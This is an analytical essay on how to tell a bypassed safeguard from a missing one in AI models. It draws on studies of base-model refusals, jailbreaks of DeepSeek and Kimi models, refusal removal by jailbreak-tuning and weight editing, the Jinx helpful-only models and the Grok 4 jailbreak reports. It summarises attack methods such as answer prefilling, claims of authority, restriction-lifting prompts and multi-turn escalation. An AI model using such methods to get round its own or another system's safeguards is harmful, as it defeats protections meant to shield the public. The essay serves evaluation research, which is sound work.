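A developer can also try to make a base model safe on purpose. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split their pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a verdict after each one. They labelled harmless passages "Safe" and harmful ones "Unsafe" with a category, and followed each "Unsafe" verdict with a marker that ends the document. A model trained on this text learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is "Unsafe".

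Researchers tested 1.7-billion-parameter base models on harmful requests recast as the opening of a text for the model to continue. An ordinary base model produced harmful continuations 9.89% of the time, and the model with verdicts did so 2.92% of the time. A variant that added short hints about how each passage leads to the next had a rate of 1.01%. The researchers call these figures attack success rates, but they are closer to direct compliance rates because the tests involved no attack.

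Their ordinary model started from a low rate, probably because it was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages already filtered for quality and safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reported 44% for a standard base model and 11% for one designed to be safe, so its safe model did slightly worse than the later study's ordinary one. The two studies used different training data and may have judged the outputs differently.

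*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also tests base models by having them complete the beginning of a harmful prompt. Unlike the conversations that Kissane and colleagues used, these prompts don't lead into an assistant's reply, so a base model could do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

Safeguards of this kind may not survive the next stage of training. The model trained on verdicts lost its advantage after Li and colleagues gave it ordinary chat training, which included safety data but no verdicts. When an attack supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the model gave unsafe answers 65% of the time, compared with 64% for a model never trained on verdicts. When both stages of training included verdicts, the rate was 7%.

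The researchers also found a weakness in data filtering. They invented a world of fictional drugs and health effects, in which the only harmful knowledge was which drug to use to cause a given injury. They removed every statement of that knowledge from the training text and then taught the model to refuse harmful questions. When they supplied the start of the answer, the model still answered 31% of those questions correctly. The training text still said, for example, that a certain drug causes heart failure, so the model could infer which drug to use to cause it. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering can therefore be a real safeguard even if the model can still infer much of what the developer removed.

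### Refusing and being unable to answer

A model that cannot answer may appear to be refusing. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in West Africa. The model "refused" all 500, but the judge, another language model, rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. On 200 benign Hausa prompts, it scored only 25.6% for helpfulness, even with half credit for partial answers.

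The judge could label responses to harmful prompts only as safe or unsafe, so broken Hausa counted as a refusal. Further training on Hausa safety examples improved the wording in some versions, but every version had a refusal rate of 100%, so the rate could not show which versions had learned anything.

Lemofouet and colleagues use "base model" to mean the model before their own training. That model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. Yu and colleagues used the term just as loosely for Mistral. The Hausa result is therefore not direct evidence about models that have only been pretrained. It does show how a refusal rate can mislead when a model can barely answer, which is a common problem with base models.

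Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, describe a common belief that base models have a safeguard against misuse because they follow instructions badly. To test it, they put 240 harmful questions to several base models and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. When asked plainly, Llama 2 7B usually tried to answer, scoring 3.93 for doing what the user asked, but its answers were thin, scoring only 2.01 for depth and 2.18 for technical detail.

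Wang and colleagues write that base models rarely reject requests, but Qi and colleagues had found refusals in the base version of the same Llama 2 7B. The prompt layout may partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues labeled the two parts of their plain prompt as a query and an answer, so it didn't mention an assistant. If base models refuse because they are predicting an assistant's words, we would expect fewer refusals with this layout. However, the studies also used different questions and scored the responses differently.

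### Is an unplanned refusal a safeguard?

If a safeguard is something a developer or operator adds to stop harmful outputs, LLaMA 1's refusals do not qualify. As far as anyone knows, nobody added them, and the model learned to refuse by predicting ordinary web text, just as it learned to spell. The verdicts in Li and colleagues' training text do qualify, because the researchers added them to stop harmful outputs.

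Gemma 2's developers wrote that they filtered its pretraining data to make both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions less likely to produce harmful content, so the base model does have a safeguard. But they may not have expected the base model to refuse requests, and it is not clear that the filtering is why it does.

One could object that the reason for a refusal doesn't matter to the user. Someone who asks LLaMA 1 for a fraud script and gets a "no" has still been refused. Under a counterfactual criterion that requires only a refusal, getting the script by altering the request would be a jailbreak. Under the stricter definition, two base models could refuse in exactly the same words, and only one of them would have a safeguard.

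Still, it seems better to keep the stricter definition and describe the rest as refusals without a safeguard. Calling them safeguards would give developers credit for something they did not build and may not know about. It would also suggest that these refusals are reliable, when changing the description of the speaker can make most of them appear or disappear. A developer could perhaps turn an accidental refusal into a safeguard by measuring it, deciding to rely on it and checking that each new version still has it. There is little sign that anyone has done this with a base model.

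### Showing a base model what to do

Wang and colleagues also found that example dialogues can make base models answer harmful requests, with results about as dangerous as those from models fine-tuned for misuse. They call this an attack, but giving examples is also the normal way to use a base model. Someone who wants a base model to translate a menu will usually show it a few translated dishes first, because otherwise it may add more dishes to the menu instead of translating it.

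The examples may work without bypassing a safeguard. An, Kim and Kim (2024) hypothesize in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* that a model can already learn to understand and carry out instructions during pretraining. If they are right, examples mainly indicate what kind of document the model is continuing. If the base model only rambled in response to the plain request, the user has simply found a format that works, as with the fraud script presented as the opening of a document. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the problem as getting base models to follow malicious requests "in the absence of alignment safeguards".

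The case is different if the base model refuses the plain request, because the examples have then overcome a refusal, even if nobody planned for the model to refuse. A study that reports only the final answers will mix the two cases. One way to separate them would be to add the same kind of examples to harmless requests. If the examples improve the harmless answers just as much, they are probably supplying little more than a format.

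Examples can also make a base model safer. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed prompt that other researchers had designed to make base models behave like aligned assistants. With this prompt, Llama 2 70B's score for doing what a malicious user asked fell from 3.55 to 1.22 out of 5. If an operator placed such a prompt before every request, it would be a system-level safeguard, and a user who got past it with further examples would be circumventing it. Without the operator's prompt, the user's examples would circumvent nothing unless the model's developer had built a safeguard into pretraining.

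## When open weights come with refusal training, what counts as getting round it?

With a base model, it is often hard to tell whether an altered request overcame a refusal or just supplied a format the model could use. Chat models mostly remove that doubt, because their developers trained them to answer plain requests, so a refusal is more likely to be deliberate. But open-weight chat models vary widely in how often they refuse. Developers give them anywhere from a little refusal training to a great deal, and third parties remove the refusals from some models and publish the altered weights.

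### Models that rarely refuse

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small chat model from Mistral AI, complied with about 70% of harmful requests when Kim and Kim tested it, so most harmful requests need no attack to succeed. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the Instruct model as a quick demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and states that the Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanisms".

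According to 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*, Mistral added the notice to its first 7B release only after a researcher named Röttger had posted on Twitter about the kind of responses the model gave. The notice did not change the model. But under a definition that depends on what the developer intended, it is some of the best evidence available, even though Mistral added it after the release.

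The other 30% of requests are harder to classify. Kim and Kim point out that Mistral has not disclosed how it aligned the model, so its refusals could come from a little safety data or from ordinary pretraining, like LLaMA 1's. Someone who rewords one of these requests until it works may be circumventing a safeguard or only getting past a refusal that nobody planned.

A small amount of safety training would have made the case much clearer. When Kim and Kim trained the base version of the same model with their 256 safety examples, it complied with 0% to 8% of plain harmful requests, depending on how they worded the examples and which requests they tested. The version trained on ordinary refusals still complied with an average of 16% of requests across four collections that include jailbreak-style prompts. This model did have a safeguard to circumvent, but some of those prompts are plain requests,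 so not all of the 16% is circumvention.

### Models that refuse until someone changes the text

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a much clearer case. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of the model on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every plain request. Under three kinds of attack, it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

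None of the attacks took much skill. One told the model that its usual restrictions did not apply, and worked every time. Someone had shared that prompt on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without modification. Another attack claimed special authority for the user, and a third supplied the opening of the model's answer. Each of those two succeeded 99.6% of the time. The most laborious attack took about two and a half hours to prepare. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so its compliant answers were not just nonsense.

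FAR.AI found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of plain requests. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%.

These are among the clearest cases of circumvention. The weights and the harmful question stayed the same, and only the surrounding text changed. Repeated tries cannot explain the difference. If every plain request had an independent 0.3% chance of working, someone would have to send it about 1,700 times to match the 99.4% chance of success from one attempt with the changed text.

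Even so, the definition from Wei and colleagues is too narrow for open weights. It assumes an attacker who has only a chat interface, so it would exclude some of these attacks. Two of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed more access than that. DeepSeek's official API provided it, and anyone who runs a downloaded model also has it, because they control all the text the model processes.

Struppek and colleagues note that DeepSeek cannot fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. An attack that works on those copies today will keep working on them, even if DeepSeek blocks it on its own service.

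A model can refuse most harmful requests and still have a large gap in its safeguards. CAISI, a U.S. government body that evaluates AI systems, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model helped with this and with offensive cyber operations "without pushback". The safeguard seems to have been absent for these tasks, regardless of how the model handled requests about other dangers, such as nerve agents.

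Moonshot tried a different safeguard for K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. The cuts reduced the model's hacking ability, but by far less than the rest of the new training had increased it. A user who gets help with hacking tasks the model can still do has not circumvented this safeguard, because it was meant to limit the model's ability, not to make it refuse requests.

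### Taking the refusals out

Anyone with the weights can also change the model instead of rewording requests. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, compared two ways of doing this on six models. Jailbreak-tuning trains the model further on data that includes some harmful requests, combined with jailbreak instructions and compliant answers. Weight orthogonalization edits the weights so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction, the internal pattern that Kissane and colleagues steered in base models. People often call models edited this way "abliterated", a word that also appears in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a West Point journal article on terrorist misuse of AI.

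The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in StrongREJECT's question set that each model refused, and the percentage of 1,000 cyberattack requests for which a judge rated its response as helpful to the attacker.

| Model | Refused: original | Refused: jailbreak-tuned | Refused: edited | Cyber help: original | Cyber help: jailbreak-tuned | Cyber help: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
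| Qwen3-4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 92.7 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 59.0 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Both methods reduced refusals in every model, but Halloran concludes that fewer refusals are "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability". For example, jailbreak-tuning cut refusals by more than half in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, but made the model less useful for cyberattacks. It also made the model worse at writing jailbreaks for other models, lowering its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 67.5% to 49.5%. Editing the weights barely reduced the model's refusals, but raised that success rate to 77.5%.

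The likely reason is that jailbreak-tuning damaged the models. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 79.9% to 30.9%, and the share of its summaries with factual inconsistencies rose from 54.7% to 96.7%. Editing left that instruction-following score almost unchanged. Jailbreak-tuning may not always do this damage. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reported using a variant of it to strip the guardrails from DeepSeek-R1 while preserving the quality of its responses. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any of Halloran's models, and the training may have differed too.

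The Llama row suggests that even the "necessary" part of Halloran's conclusion holds only where the model would otherwise refuse. The original model refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests but helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so removing its refusals made almost no difference to the cyberattack results.

One of the "original" models, Qwen2.5-14B, may have been a base model. Halloran describes it as instruction-tuned but lists it under the name of Qwen's base release. If so, it is another base model with a high refusal rate (80.5%), and at least some of what the two methods removed may not have been a safeguard.

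Further training can restore refusals that were removed. Halloran trained the six edited models on an ordinary instruction dataset, and all of them regained some refusals. One refused more often than it had originally. Halloran did this to reduce the danger, so the restored refusals were a safeguard. A hobbyist who ran the same training just to get better answers would have restored them by accident.

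### The safety gap

Halloran measured refusals and capability separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine the two in a single number. They measure a model's accuracy, *A*, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and its compliance, *C*, the share of dangerous biology requests it answers. They call the product of the two the model's effective dangerous capability. Then they remove the safeguards, measure both again and take the difference:

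$$\text{safety gap} = A_{\text{after}}\,C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}\,C_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of the requests, for a product of 0.07. After someone removes its refusals, it gets 68% right and complies with 90%, for a product of about 0.61. The safety gap is the difference between the two products, 0.54, and nearly all of it comes from the increase in compliance.

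The tests covered Llama 3 chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models contained more knowledge of dangerous biology, and compliance rose sharply in the modified versions, so the gap between them and the originals grew with size. An attacker may learn a lot from a large model with no refusals but can learn little from a small one.

The measure is rough. It multiplies results from two different tests, and picking the right answer from a list is much easier than writing useful instructions. A model that guessed at random among four options and complied with everything would score 0.25. The toolkit also includes only two removal methods, and its developers designed it for chat models, so it may need changes to work on a base model.

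A gap close to zero is ambiguous. Mistral's Instruct model would probably have a small gap because it already complies with most harmful requests, so removing its refusals could add little. A model whose refusals survived every attempt at removal would also have a small gap. The "before" and "after" products would be very different in the two cases, so a study should report both products along with the difference between them.

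### What Jinx is for

Removing refusals can also be the purpose of a release. Large AI companies keep helpful-only models for internal testing but seldom share them. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) released equivalents built from open-weight models in the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The Jinx models refused between 0% and 3% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 0%, with little loss in reasoning or mathematics. Qwen3-8B lost more, with its mathematics score falling from 75.0% to 63.3%.

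Zhao and Dong suggest comparing a safety-trained model's answers with those from Jinx, and treating a close match on a harmful request as a sign that the safety training failed. They also suggest using Jinx to generate examples of harmful answers for people who build filters, since a model that refuses will not write them. Their other suggestion is to have Jinx serve as the uncooperative participant in an experiment with several AI systems.

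In a company's own helpful-only model, the safeguard may never have existed. In Jinx, Zhao and Dong removed one.

Zhao and Dong wrote that nobody should deploy Jinx in a product or give end users access to it. But they published the weights, so they rely on whoever downloads them to comply. They also argued that the release posed little risk because open-weight models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. That argument has become harder to make for new releases. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Moonshot model matched a leading closed model from six months earlier on three simulated hacking exercises.

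### One removal and 200,000 answers

Suppose someone removes the refusals from a chat model and uploads the result. Ten thousand people download it, each makes 20 harmful requests, and the model complies with all of them. Were there 200,000 jailbreaks, one, or none?

The person who changed the weights defeated a safeguard. The people who downloaded the copy did not, because the refusals had been removed before they received it and were absent when they used it. Some of them may have chosen the copy because it doesn't refuse, but they didn't get past a safeguard by choosing it.

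There is a good case for calling the removal itself a jailbreak, as MITRE does when it includes changes to the weights. Editing the weights is closer to jailbreaking a phone than rewording a prompt is. MITRE's catalog is also meant to help defenders, who have to worry about both methods. Researchers already use the word this way, as in "jailbreak-tuning".

The case for a narrower usage is mainly about measurement. Write *p*<sub>M</sub> for the earlier probability *p* of a harmful answer when the model is *M*. A prompt attack and a removal then involve different comparisons:

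$$\text{prompt attack: } p_M(P) \text{ low},\; p_M(P') \text{ high} \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } p_M(P) \text{ low},\; p_{M'}(P) \text{ high}$$

A prompt attack changes the request to *P*′ and keeps the same model, while a removal changes the model to *M*′ and keeps the same request. If a benchmark combined the two in a single success rate, a reader could not tell whether the original model was easy to get past with a prompt or easy to edit. The remedies also differ, because an operator can block a known prompt but can do nothing about an edited copy on someone else's computer.

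The narrower usage seems better for evaluations. An evaluator can keep "jailbreak" for attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged, call changing the weights to suppress refusals a "removal", and call the result an "unaligned model" if it now has little tendency to refuse. MITRE's broader usage does little harm as long as the writer says that the weights changed.

The later answers should not count as jailbreaks under either usage. Whoever edited and published the new version is also a developer and intended the model to give these answers, even if the original developer intended it to withhold them. Similarly, people who jailbroke an iPhone did not call each app they installed afterwards another jailbreak.

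"Jailbroken model" is also a misleading name for the result, because editing often removes only some of the refusals. After editing, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still refused 70.6% of harmful requests. If a user reworded one of those requests and got an answer, that would be a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even though the label suggests the model has no refusals left.

Removing refusal training sometimes involves getting past another safeguard. Halloran describes earlier work in which researchers jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had to evade its moderation system to do so. Someone who edits downloaded weights on their own computer has no such system to evade.

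### The filter that nobody installed

A developer's filters do not come with the weights, so a user who runs a downloaded model may get an answer that the hosted version would have blocked. The user has got round a safeguard only if the model itself refuses the plain request and they then get past its refusal training.

The ISO/IEC draft covers filters built into an AI system, so the answer under it depends on what counts as the system. It seems most sensible to count whatever is running. On the user's laptop, that is a model with no filter, so the safeguard is absent. If the developer had packaged a filter with the weights and the user had deleted it, the user would have removed a safeguard. If a hospital had installed the same model behind a filter and an employee had disguised a request to get it past the filter, the employee would have circumvented a safeguard.

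Some people download a model specifically to avoid the filter on the hosted version. That may break the license or the spirit of the release, but it isn't circumvention, because the downloaded copy has no such filter to get around.

Evaluators comparing a model with and without a provider's filter need to keep everything else the same. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on a first-party service with the provider's filter on, and tested the official weights on another company's servers with no such filter. But the model's reasoning mode was on in the first setup and off in the second, so any difference in the rate of harmful answers could come from the filter, the reasoning mode, or both.

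## When a hosted model gives a harmful answer, was a safeguard bypassed or missing?

A harmful answer alone rarely shows whether a safeguard was bypassed or missing. A hosted model may have a filter that reads the request, a system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to the conversation), its own refusal training, and another filter that reads the answer. Companies do not always say which of these they use. Agarwal could at least compare the hosted version of Kimi K3 with its weights, but outsiders cannot do that with a closed model.

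### Who refused?

Refusals can be nearly as hard to interpret, since a short apology may come from the model or from a filter with a stock reply. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace the source of refusals by sending 19 models the same 141 research prompts about protein design, some harmless and some involving dangerous pathogens or toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher on Anthropic's service than elsewhere. The same reason code appeared in 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which the researchers take as a sign that the service used a few templates and that the refusals did not come from the model reasoning about each case.

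The researchers also tried different system prompts on a smaller set of requests. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Either a filter that ignores the system prompt or thorough refusal training would produce this pattern. The reason codes are weaker evidence than they appear, because they seem to come from the judges who classified the responses, and those judges might give the same code to nearly any refusal on safety grounds. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess about what happens inside the service.

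Some services give better clues. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 get an explicit notice when its cybersecurity or biology filter triggers, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Agarwal found a cruder clue to a possible filter. Moonshot's hosted Kimi K3 returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whereas a model that refuses normally writes something.

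The same audit shows how a filter can make a model seem to know less than it does. The service blocked 757 of the 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology put to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered 65.1% of the others correctly, but because blocked questions counted as wrong, its overall score was 26.4%, about what guessing would give.

A safeguard can also act without being visible in the model's answers. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use about two days after the first biology tests. Agarwal searched the logs and found no request that OpenAI had refused or cut short for that reason. Anyone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that OpenAI had no safeguard against this kind of use.

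### Two reports on Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Over the next two days, a safety tester asked it about nerve agents, fentanyl, plague bacteria and nuclear weapons, and reported online that it had supplied detailed instructions. The requests were nearly plain. At most, the tester added a weak excuse about education or told the model to disregard other instructions. Summaries of the model's reasoning often noted that a request was dangerous, and the answer followed anyway. "This isn't a jailbreak situation," the tester wrote.

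By July 11, the security firm NeuralTrust had jailbroken the same model. Its researchers combined two known multi-turn attacks, which lead a conversation toward a harmful answer in small steps without stating the request outright. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* gives success rates of 67% for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxins. The firm's own account, *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), adds that the researchers worked by hand through xAI's live API, with no system prompt, and counted only step-by-step harmful instructions as a success.

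One report describes a model with almost no safeguards, and the other describes a model whose safeguards took some skill to defeat. NeuralTrust's best evidence for a safeguard is that its first prompts failed. They were too direct and triggered the model's safeguards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* also reports, so the researchers switched to milder ones. Some part of the system was evidently detecting harmful requests, at least in conversations about firebombs and drugs.

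Both reports can be right if the safeguards covered some topics and not others. Patchy refusal training could easily produce a model that refuses questions about Molotov cocktails but answers questions about nerve agents. Alternatively, the model may have reacted more to the attempted manipulation than to the topic, in which case a clumsy attack could have failed where a plain question would have worked.

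Neither report rules this out, because neither includes a plain request. NeuralTrust did not report asking for the instructions directly, so we can't tell how much of the 67% the attack added. The tester came much closer, but claiming an educational purpose is still an alteration, though a weak one. If Grok 4 would have refused without that claim, the tester had found a very easy jailbreak. Resending the same requests without the claim would have settled the matter in a few minutes.

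NeuralTrust's toxin result is surprising given what the tester found. Its elaborate attack worked 30% of the time in a category that included chemical weapons, while the tester got instructions for two nerve agents by doing little more than asking. However, the tester published examples rather than a success rate, and may have asked for different things. The tester also seems to have used the consumer product, while NeuralTrust used the API, so they may have tested different versions of the service.

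SplxAI, another security firm, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and found that without a system prompt, Grok 4 obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attempts. CyberScoop reported that a good system prompt made a real difference. Business customers usually write their own, so xAI left part of the model's protection to them. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers who use the model through its cloud, likewise tells them to add safety messages and Microsoft's content filter, and warns that the filter may not cover every kind of harm. On this view, NeuralTrust and SplxAI tested a product that was not fully set up.

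xAI had also not published a safety report at the time, so outsiders could not check these results against one. Nolan (2025) covered the omission in Fortune a week after the launch, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

### What changed when xAI added filters

On July 15, the tester reported that xAI had added simple keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm queries. The filters blocked certain questions but none of the approaches in the original report.

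xAI published its own account on August 20. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that use a model to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For hacking, xAI relied on the model's refusals, reasoning that Grok 4 was still much weaker than human professionals at complete attacks. The company had also put its refusal policy into the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. It then tested thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported that the model answered 0% of the plain ones and at most 1% of those with a jailbreak attached.

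These figures don't contradict the July reports, because xAI had changed the system in between. xAI's finding that putting the policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers partly supports those reports, since it means the model gave many more without it. The model's refusal training presumably prevented far fewer harmful answers than the system prompt did.

Even the later system had exceptions. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, calls xAI's claims dubious because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about synthesizing sarin. The post also says this may be intentional and the safeguards "narrow but effective". xAI's description partly supports this, since the company aimed its weapons filters at detailed help with particular critical steps, so a general account of a nerve agent's chemistry might pass by design.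 An outsider would need xAI's exact criteria to tell whether the sarin answers were general enough to be allowed on those grounds.

The filters also changed what a harmful answer would indicate about Grok 4's safeguards. Suppose the model gave the same nerve agent instructions in response to the same plain request on July 10, before the filters were added, and on July 20, after they were. The July 10 answer would suggest that no safeguard covered the request, while the July 20 answer would suggest that a filter covered it but failed to detect it. If the user had to swap a keyword to get the July 20 answer, that would be a bypass.

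### Four explanations for one answer

A harmful answer from a hosted model can have at least four explanations. There may be no safeguard for that kind of request. The provider may have meant to allow the answer. A safeguard that covers the request may have missed it, even though the user didn't disguise it. Or the user may have bypassed a safeguard that would have stopped the same request if asked plainly.

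| Explanation | Plain request, sent several times | Similar plain requests | Provider's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | Usually answered | Usually answered | Forbids the answer or does not mention it |
| Intended permission | Usually answered | Usually answered | Allows it |
| Missed detection | Answered at least sometimes | Mostly stopped | Forbids it |
| Bypass | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Forbids it |

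There is no safeguard in the case of a gap or an intended permission, while a bypass gets around an existing one. A missed detection is harder to classify because a safeguard exists but fails to stop a direct request. Examples include the company chatbot that wrote fraud scripts against its own policy and Llama 2 when it eventually answered a question it usually refused.

Of the evidence in the table, only a published policy can distinguish a gap in the safeguards from behavior the provider permits, and only if it is detailed enough. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) has a fairly specific list of prohibited crimes, including social engineering attacks, hacking and making explosives. Later policies leave more to judgment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to break the law, without over-refusing sensitive requests.

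OpenAI's safe-completion training makes some harmful-looking answers intentional too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a July 4th party or building explosives, and a developer who trains a model to give safe, partial help with such questions expects it to give some answer. A judge who marked every substantive answer as a failure would count this intended behavior as a jailbreak.

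Whether an answer is permitted can also depend on who is asking. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave trusted organizations a version without safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If a trusted organization asked that version for help attacking its own network, Anthropic would have permitted the answer. The same answer from the public version might mean that a filter had failed.

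Evaluators can distinguish a bypass from other explanations by also making the harmful request plainly, without the attack. They cannot assume that the model will refuse, even if it is a well-known commercial one. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three of the models failed to refuse them. An attack that got those models to answer the same prompts would have had little to bypass. Evaluators also need to send the plain requests through the same service as the attack and at about the same time. A refusal after xAI's change on July 15 would have provided very little evidence of what NeuralTrust had faced on July 11.

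Knowing whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model helps testers tell whether the filter missed a harmful question or doesn't cover that topic. If a filter blocks nine questions about nerve agents and lets a tenth through, it was probably meant to block the tenth too. If the filter never blocks questions about hacking and the model writes all the refusals, the filter doesn't cover hacking and the model is the only safeguard. Providers can make the source of a refusal easier to identify by labeling their refusals, or harder by adding protection that testers can't see. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the API adds a fixed safety message to the start of the system prompt. Testers who supply no system prompt are therefore still testing the model with one.

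A harmful answer can have different explanations at different layers. Suppose Grok 4 had written the script for defrauding pensioners when someone asked plainly in September 2025. xAI's refusal policy named fraud, so the model should have refused but failed to. The input filters had a gap, because they covered weapons, self-harm and child abuse material but not fraud. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, still lists the same topics as examples of what the filters reject. xAI could fix the failure by improving the model's refusals or by extending the filters.

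### Kimi K3 with its safeguards, American models without theirs

In their assessment of Kimi K3, British and American evaluators asked the model to write exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and to attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either, a result that is easy to misread as a jailbreak. The evaluators published the assessment on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and four days before the weights came out, and updated it on August 12.

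The assessment describes no refusal that the evaluators had to overcome; they gave the model a task and it tried to do it. This could be a gap in Moonshot's safeguards or something Moonshot was content to allow, and the assessment doesn't show which. Agarwal's results suggest a gap. The hosted service returned empty replies to 93.1% of a set of biology questions that Agarwal classed as benign, so Moonshot's biology filter was strict, perhaps too strict. Moonshot may have allowed attacks on simulated networks because it had not yet built a filter for them.

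The American closed models in the comparison ran with their system-level safeguards disabled. UK AISI / CAISI explain that this reduced refusals and let them measure the models' full capability, and that the public versions have the safeguards switched on. In the terms used earlier, these safeguards were removed, and the evaluators did not use a trick to get around them. Any refusal training in the weights was presumably still there.

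The comparison is therefore about ability. The attack on the simulated network takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 also tried to develop 41 exploits, but none achieved full control of the target program. The leading models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. A member of the public who wanted help with hacking might still have got further with Kimi K3 if the filters on the stronger models had blocked the request at the start, but the assessment did not test this.

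### Where the system ends

Before measuring a system's safeguards, an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the system, and this choice can determine the result. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, presents an index of 56 models. It tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. The company wants to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model, and such a person would run open weights without the classifiers.

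That is a sensible way to measure access to harmful answers. It is a poor way to compare how well developers trained their models, because only the proprietary ones get outside help. Let *f* be the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, and *r* the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses. The overall refusal rate is

$$R = f + (1-f)\,r$$

If two models with the same weights each refused 80% of harmful requests, and one sat behind a filter that blocked 90% of the rest, that model would score 98% and the other 80%.

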